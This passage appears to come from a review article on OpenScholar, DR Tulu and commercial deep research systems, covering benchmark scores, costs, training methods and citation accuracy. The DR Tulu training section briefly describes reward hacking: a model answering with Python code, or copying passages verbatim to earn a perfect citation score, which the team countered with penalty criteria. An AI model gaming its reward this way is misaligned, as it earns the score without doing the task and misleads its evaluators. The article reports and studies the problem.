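OpenScholar has lost its lead over commercial AI systems. Its main comparison was with GPT-4o answering without searching, but OpenAI, Google and Perplexity now sell systems that search for sources before they answer. On a newer version of OpenScholar's own computer science test, OpenScholar-8B scored 58.0 out of 100 and OpenAI's Deep Research scored 79.4.

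Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia objected in a May newsletter article, *OpenScholar Synthesizes Scientific Literature and Reduces Hallucitations* (Turner, 2026), that the team had compared OpenScholar only with "now-deprecated ancient models". He wrote that it had not been tested against GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or the deep research tools from Google and Perplexity, and that whether a specialised system would keep its edge over them was an open question. The objection is fair, but Bragg and colleagues had provided part of the answer in 2025, when they ran OpenScholar-8B and several commercial systems of that year on the same questions.

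### Fixed steps and deep research

OpenScholar's software sets the order of steps: search, draft, criticise, search again up to three times, revise and check the citations. The language model does the writing at each step, but it can't add or reorder steps. In a deep research system, the model decides what to do next.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, describe how this works in Ai2's own deep research model, DR Tulu-8B. Asai led the project with Rulin Shao, and they presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. At every step the model can write down its reasoning, call a search tool or give its final answer. In simplified form:

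sᵢ₊₁ = sᵢ + aᵢ + oᵢ

Here sᵢ is all the text so far, starting with the question. The model's next action is aᵢ, such as a search query, and oᵢ is what the search returns. The plus signs mean adding text to the end. The process stops when the model writes an answer or reaches a limit on searches.

Each query can therefore depend on the results of the one before. In the invented bird example, OpenScholar's model wrote both of its later queries before it had the results of either. A deep research system could find the laboratory study of red and green light, identify that all the birds were caged, and then search for tests of coloured light on wild birds. If that search returned a study from an offshore platform, the system could look for similar studies.

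This freedom is useful only if the model makes good choices. Bragg and colleagues found that weaker models often took extra steps or got stuck in loops. A simple agent could cost twice as much to run with a cheap model as with an expensive one, and also score lower.

### OpenScholar's score on the successor benchmark

ScholarQA-CS2 is Ai2's successor to the 100 computer science questions in ScholarQABench. Bragg and colleagues took 8,000 random queries from users of OpenScholar's public demo, had a language model pick out clear research questions in computer science, and checked 200 of them by hand to get the final 100.

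The score is the plain average of four parts:

- **Coverage:** how many of the important points the answer includes.
- **Relevance:** the share of paragraphs that address the question.
- **Citation precision:** the share of citations that support their claim at least partially.
- **Citation recall:** the share of claims that their citations fully support.

Citations therefore make up half of the score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scores the answers. The points that an answer should cover come from the answers of ten AI systems, and an essential point counts twice as much as a valuable one.

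The table gives some of Bragg and colleagues' results. They list OpenScholar-8B under its newer name, OpenSciLM. Scholar QA is Ai2's own later system, and a "search loop" is a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and searching.

| System | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Scholar QA with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7 | $0.126 |
| Elicit | 85.5 | – |
| FutureHouse Crow | 81.1 | $0.107 |
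| GPT-5 in a search loop | 79.8 | $0.373 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.4 | $1.803 |
| Scholar QA with GPT-4o mini | 78.5 | $0.012 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 67.3 | $0.416 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 58.0 | $0.004 |
| GPT-4o in a search loop | 53.3 | $0.101 |

OpenScholar-8B scored 21 points below OpenAI Deep Research. Both margins of error are below 3 points, so chance can't explain the gap. GPT-5 in the search loop used the same Ai2 collection of papers as OpenScholar and still scored 22 points more, so access to papers isn't the main reason for the gap. OpenScholar-8B's lead over PaperQA2 is probably out of date, because FutureHouse, the laboratory that developed PaperQA2, now offers Crow, which scored 23 points more than OpenScholar-8B.

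Part of the original claim holds up rather well. OpenScholar-8B scored 4.7 points higher than GPT-4o at about a twenty-fifth of the cost, even though GPT-4o could search this time, which makes the comparison fairer than the one in the *Nature* abstract. The lead is only slightly larger than its margin of error, and someone could probably build a better agent around GPT-4o, but the result suggests that OpenScholar was a good system for its time.

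The benchmark has some biases. Bragg and colleagues tested five systems by leaving each one's answers out of the process that produces the coverage points. Coverage scores fell by 2.5 points on average for three of the five, including Scholar QA. It is unclear whether OpenScholar was among the ten systems that supplied the points. If it wasn't, it may have lost a few points for coverage, which would lower its total by about one point. Experts who ranked answers from six systems also consistently disliked Elicit's, even though it has one of the highest scores in the table. A lead of a few points on ScholarQA-CS2 is therefore weak evidence that researchers would prefer a system, but OpenScholar trails by much more than that.

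### Does the low price make up for it?

OpenScholar's obvious advantage is its price. OpenScholar-8B costs $0.004 per question, about 450 times less than OpenAI Deep Research and 90 times less than GPT-5 in the search loop. No system in Bragg and colleagues' results was cheaper.

This argument became weaker when Ai2 built cheap systems that performed better. Scholar QA with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, costs about one cent per question and scored 20 points higher than OpenScholar-8B. Few people would accept a worse answer to save less than a cent. GPT-4o mini also came out before the OpenScholar preprint, so newer language models can't fully explain the gap. Ai2 had improved the system around the model, or at least adapted it to this benchmark's scoring criteria.

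### Scholar QA and Asta

In its post on the *Nature* article, Ai2 describes OpenScholar as the groundwork for Scholar QA, which later became the report-writing part of a larger product called Asta. Scholar QA still follows a fixed sequence of steps, but its search differs from OpenScholar's in several ways.

Singh and colleagues' system combines vector search, which OpenScholar's retriever also uses, with keyword search, which helps with rare names and technical terms that vectors may not represent precisely. It ranks the combined results by a weighted sum of both scores. A reranker then keeps the best 50 passages, compared with ten in OpenScholar.

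Singh and colleagues also store the vectors with binary quantization, which reduces each number in a vector to one bit. The same method would shrink the index for OpenScholar's 234 million passages from roughly 719 GB to 22 GB, small enough for a good desktop computer. The search becomes less exact, but a reranker can correct some of the errors.

Ai2 launched Asta on 26 August 2025. Ai2 (2025) presented it as a set of tools to "assist (not replace)" researchers, together with AstaBench, the benchmark suite that contains ScholarQA-CS2. Besides Scholar QA, the tools include Paper Finder, which searches for papers, and others that build comparison tables, analyse data or run experiments. Answering questions from the literature is one of the easier tasks in the suite. The best systems score over 80 on it, but only 43 on building a literature review table and 34 on data analysis.

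The drawback of a fixed sequence is that it handles every question the same way. Shao and colleagues asked Scholar QA to name, in fewer than ten words, the two scientists who first isolated a certain soil bacterium. It produced two sentences with citations, the second about a scientist who had isolated a different species.

### How DR Tulu learned to search

DR Tulu-8B is about the same size as OpenScholar-8B, but it starts from Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its three tools are a Google search, a web browser and a search of scientific papers. The paper search uses Semantic Scholar's full-text service, which grew out of the index that Ai2 built for OpenScholar. On ScholarQA-CS2, 90% of DR Tulu's tool calls go to the paper search.

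At first, Qwen3-8B scored only 57.2 on ScholarQA-CS2 with these tools, about the same as OpenScholar-8B, so letting a small model plan its own searches brought no advantage by itself. The team then trained it in two stages.

In the first stage, the model imitated examples. The team gave questions to GPT-5, which wrote out its reasoning, ran searches and produced cited answers. The team discarded answers in the wrong format and, for short factual questions, those with the wrong result. Of about 16,000 examples, 5,704 began with a question from an OpenScholar user. GPT-5 had rated the users' questions beforehand and judged only a fifth of them demanding enough. This stage raised the model's score on ScholarQA-CS2 to 72.3.

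The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes its better attempts more likely. For this the team needed a way to tell which long answers were better. They used rubrics, and let the rubrics change during training:

1. Before training, a language model searches for each question and writes a few lasting criteria based on the results.
2. During training, DR Tulu writes eight answers to the question, each with its own searches.
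3. GPT-4.1 compares the eight answers and adds new criteria. These can describe a strength that only some answers have, or a flaw.
4. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, scores every answer on every criterion.
5. Training adjusts DR Tulu towards the answers with higher scores.
6. The team's software drops any new criterion on which all eight answers scored the same, and keeps up to five that separate the answers best.

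The score for an answer y to a question x is:

S(x, y) = Σ wₖ · J(rₖ, y) / Σ wₖ⁺

Here rₖ is a criterion and wₖ is its weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a flaw. J is the judge's score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well the answer fits the criterion. The sum in the denominator, marked with a plus, includes only the positive weights.

Suppose the rubric for the bird question has two positive criteria, explaining why lit buildings attract birds and comparing colours of light, each with a weight of 1. It also gives a weight of −1 to the flaw of presenting results from caged birds as if they applied to wild ones. An answer that fully explains the attraction, partly compares colours and has the flaw gets (1 + 0.5 − 1) / 2 = 0.25. Without the flaw, it would get 0.75. The original ScholarQABench rubrics had no such penalty.

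The criteria change as the model improves. If three of the eight answers mention a field experiment, GPT-4.1 might add a criterion for it. Once all eight mention it, the criterion no longer distinguishes between them and is removed. Criteria that penalise flaws also let the team respond to unexpected tricks. In a small trial with one question, which asked for a survey paper, the model sometimes answered with Python code. New criteria penalised this, and it became rarer. Such criteria can also penalise a model that copies passages word for word to get a perfect citation score.

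Searching before writing the criteria makes them more specific. Shao and colleagues counted how many criteria state what an answer should contain, such as specific benchmarks, rather than only naming a topic. The share was 22% when a language model wrote the criteria from memory and over 50% when it could use search results. The method is named after the changing part of the rubrics, but removing that part lowered average performance by at most two points.

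The second stage took 70 days and about 27,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. In that time, DR Tulu wrote about a million answers. At one point the team ran out of credit for Google searches, but the model kept improving.

Anyone can download DR Tulu's model, data and code, but its training relied a good deal on closed models. The team showed that Qwen3-8B could replace GPT-4.1 as judge and rubric writer, with a score on ScholarQA-CS2 of 85.3 instead of 85.8 after 1,000 steps. GPT-5's example searches were harder to replace. Reinforcement learning alone improved Qwen3-8B a lot, but the model did better when the team first trained it on even 5% of the examples.

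### What DR Tulu's lead consists of

DR Tulu-8B has the highest score in Shao and colleagues' comparison on ScholarQA-CS2. The table also gives the four parts of the score.

| System | Score | Coverage | Relevance | Citation precision | Citation recall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 88.3 | 92.4 | 98.8 | 90.5 | 71.6 | $0.0019 |
| Scholar QA with Claude Sonnet | 87.7 | 88.1 | 89.1 | 92.4 | 81.2 | $1.30 |
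| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 91.5 | 95.6 | 77.4 | 43.1 | $1.80 |
| GPT-5 with search | 74.8 | 92.3 | 93.8 | 67.8 | 45.6 | $0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 69.8 | 83.1 | 98.3 | 68.5 | 29.4 | $0.13 |

(The four parts for OpenAI Deep Research average 76.9, not 79.6, so they may come from a different run.)

This comparison doesn't include OpenScholar, but Bragg and colleagues reported a score of 58.0 for it on the same 100 questions, using the same scoring method. DR Tulu therefore scores about 30 points higher than OpenScholar-8B, and it is also cheaper, at $0.0019 per question. OpenAI Deep Research costs almost 950 times as much as DR Tulu. These costs are estimates from different price lists, and DR Tulu's doesn't include what Ai2 spends on running the paper search, which is free to users.

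DR Tulu's lead over the commercial systems comes almost entirely from citations. It scores within one point of GPT-5 with search and OpenAI Deep Research on coverage, and those two systems are equally close to each other. GPT-5 and OpenAI Deep Research cite whole web pages, while DR Tulu marks the exact snippet behind each claim. The team downloaded the cited pages to check them, so a claim may have lost credit if its page was behind a paywall or wouldn't load. Some of the advantage is deserved, because an exact snippet helps readers check a claim.

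DR Tulu's training also resembled this kind of test. Ai2 researchers helped build both the model and the benchmark, and both use questions from OpenScholar's demo. The lasting criteria in DR Tulu's training sort points into "answer critical" and "valuable", the same two labels the benchmark uses.

DR Tulu compares less well on other tests. Shao and colleagues also used three benchmarks from other groups, covering health, research questions from many fields, and general deep research. The average scores were 58.0 for DR Tulu, 60.0 for OpenAI Deep Research and 62.8 for GPT-5 with search. On 47 expert questions about disease-causing gene variants, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro found more of the facts the experts were looking for, although DR Tulu was competitive in how well it supported its claims. These results are still remarkable for a model with 8 billion parameters, but they make DR Tulu roughly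 equal to the commercial systems of 2025, not clearly better.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are ageing too, so Turner's objection to using GPT-4o for comparison will soon apply to them, if it doesn't already.

### Citation errors in current systems

Turner says the newest models, in his experience, invent far fewer references than GPT-4o did, particularly with extended thinking. Mobini and colleagues' results for GPT-5.5 are consistent with this, and systems that search can invent fewer still. OpenScholar's near-zero rate of invented references is therefore only a small advantage over a good deep research system.

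AI systems that search still often cite sources that don't support their claims. GPT-5 with search scored 67.8 out of 100 for citation precision on ScholarQA-CS2, even though a citation passes if it only partly supports its claim. Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same, and OpenAI Deep Research scored a little over 75. Some of the lost points come from pages that the team couldn't read properly, so the share of bad citations is probably lower than these scores suggest. Recall was worse, with citations fully supporting fewer than half of each system's claims.

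These figures can't be compared with OpenScholar-8B's citation precision of 42.5 on the older benchmark, which used stricter rules and a less reliable judge. ScholarQA-CS2 doesn't check whether the cited papers exist or whether the quotations appear in them, so Bragg and colleagues ignored quotations from systems that had no access to the literature.

### Finding the papers an expert would cite

In a paper covered by Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* (2026), academics at Oxford and Imperial College London estimate that AI could make literature reviews nearly 20 times faster, with people still needed to ensure accuracy. People may be needed at least as much to find what the AI missed.

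Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoBench*, measured how much that is. They collected 72 highly cited surveys about language models and 3,815 papers (an average of 53 per survey) that the survey writers had sorted into categories. They then gave seven deep research agents each survey's topic and asked them to find and organise the papers.

| Agent | Share of the experts' papers found | Share of its own papers that the experts cited |
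|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 20.9% | 29.3% |
| Gemini | 15.2% | 18.9% |
| Grok | 12.8% | 29.4% |
| Perplexity | 6.6% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen | 4.4% | 7.8% |
| Doubao | 3.2% | 3.8% |

The best agent found about 11 of the 53 papers. Zhang and colleagues later tested three newer agents with a neutral description of each topic, and the best of these found 25.1% of the papers. The newer agents found more mainly because they listed more papers overall, including more that the experts hadn't cited.

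Unlike in the "Spanish plume" study, paywalls can't explain much of this, because most research on language models is free on arXiv. The agents in TaxoBench even came across the expert survey in 119 of 504 runs, and its reference list would have given them most of the answers.

Another expert would leave out some of the 53 papers these experts chose and add others, so a perfect score is unrealistic, and some of the agents' "wrong" papers may have been good choices. But an agent that misses four-fifths of the papers in a highly cited survey is probably missing important ones.

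Bragg and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When the task was to find one particular biology paper, Ai2's Paper Finder had it among its first 30 results 91% of the time, compared with 83% for GPT-5 in a search loop. When the task was mostly to find all the papers that fit a description, Paper Finder scored 39.7 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 26.4. Ai2 had deliberately picked queries that were difficult for its own tool, so scores on ordinary queries would be higher. Still, a system can be good at finding a source for a claim but poor at finding everything on a topic.

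Nobody has published a TaxoBench result for OpenScholar, but the small number of passages it works from would put it at a disadvantage.

Zhang and colleagues also gave newer language models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, the experts' exact papers and asked the models only to organise them. The experts had arranged the papers in categories and subcategories almost five levels deep on average, and none of the models reached that depth. When the researchers pushed models to add levels, the models split the material into fragments and ended up further from the experts' structure.
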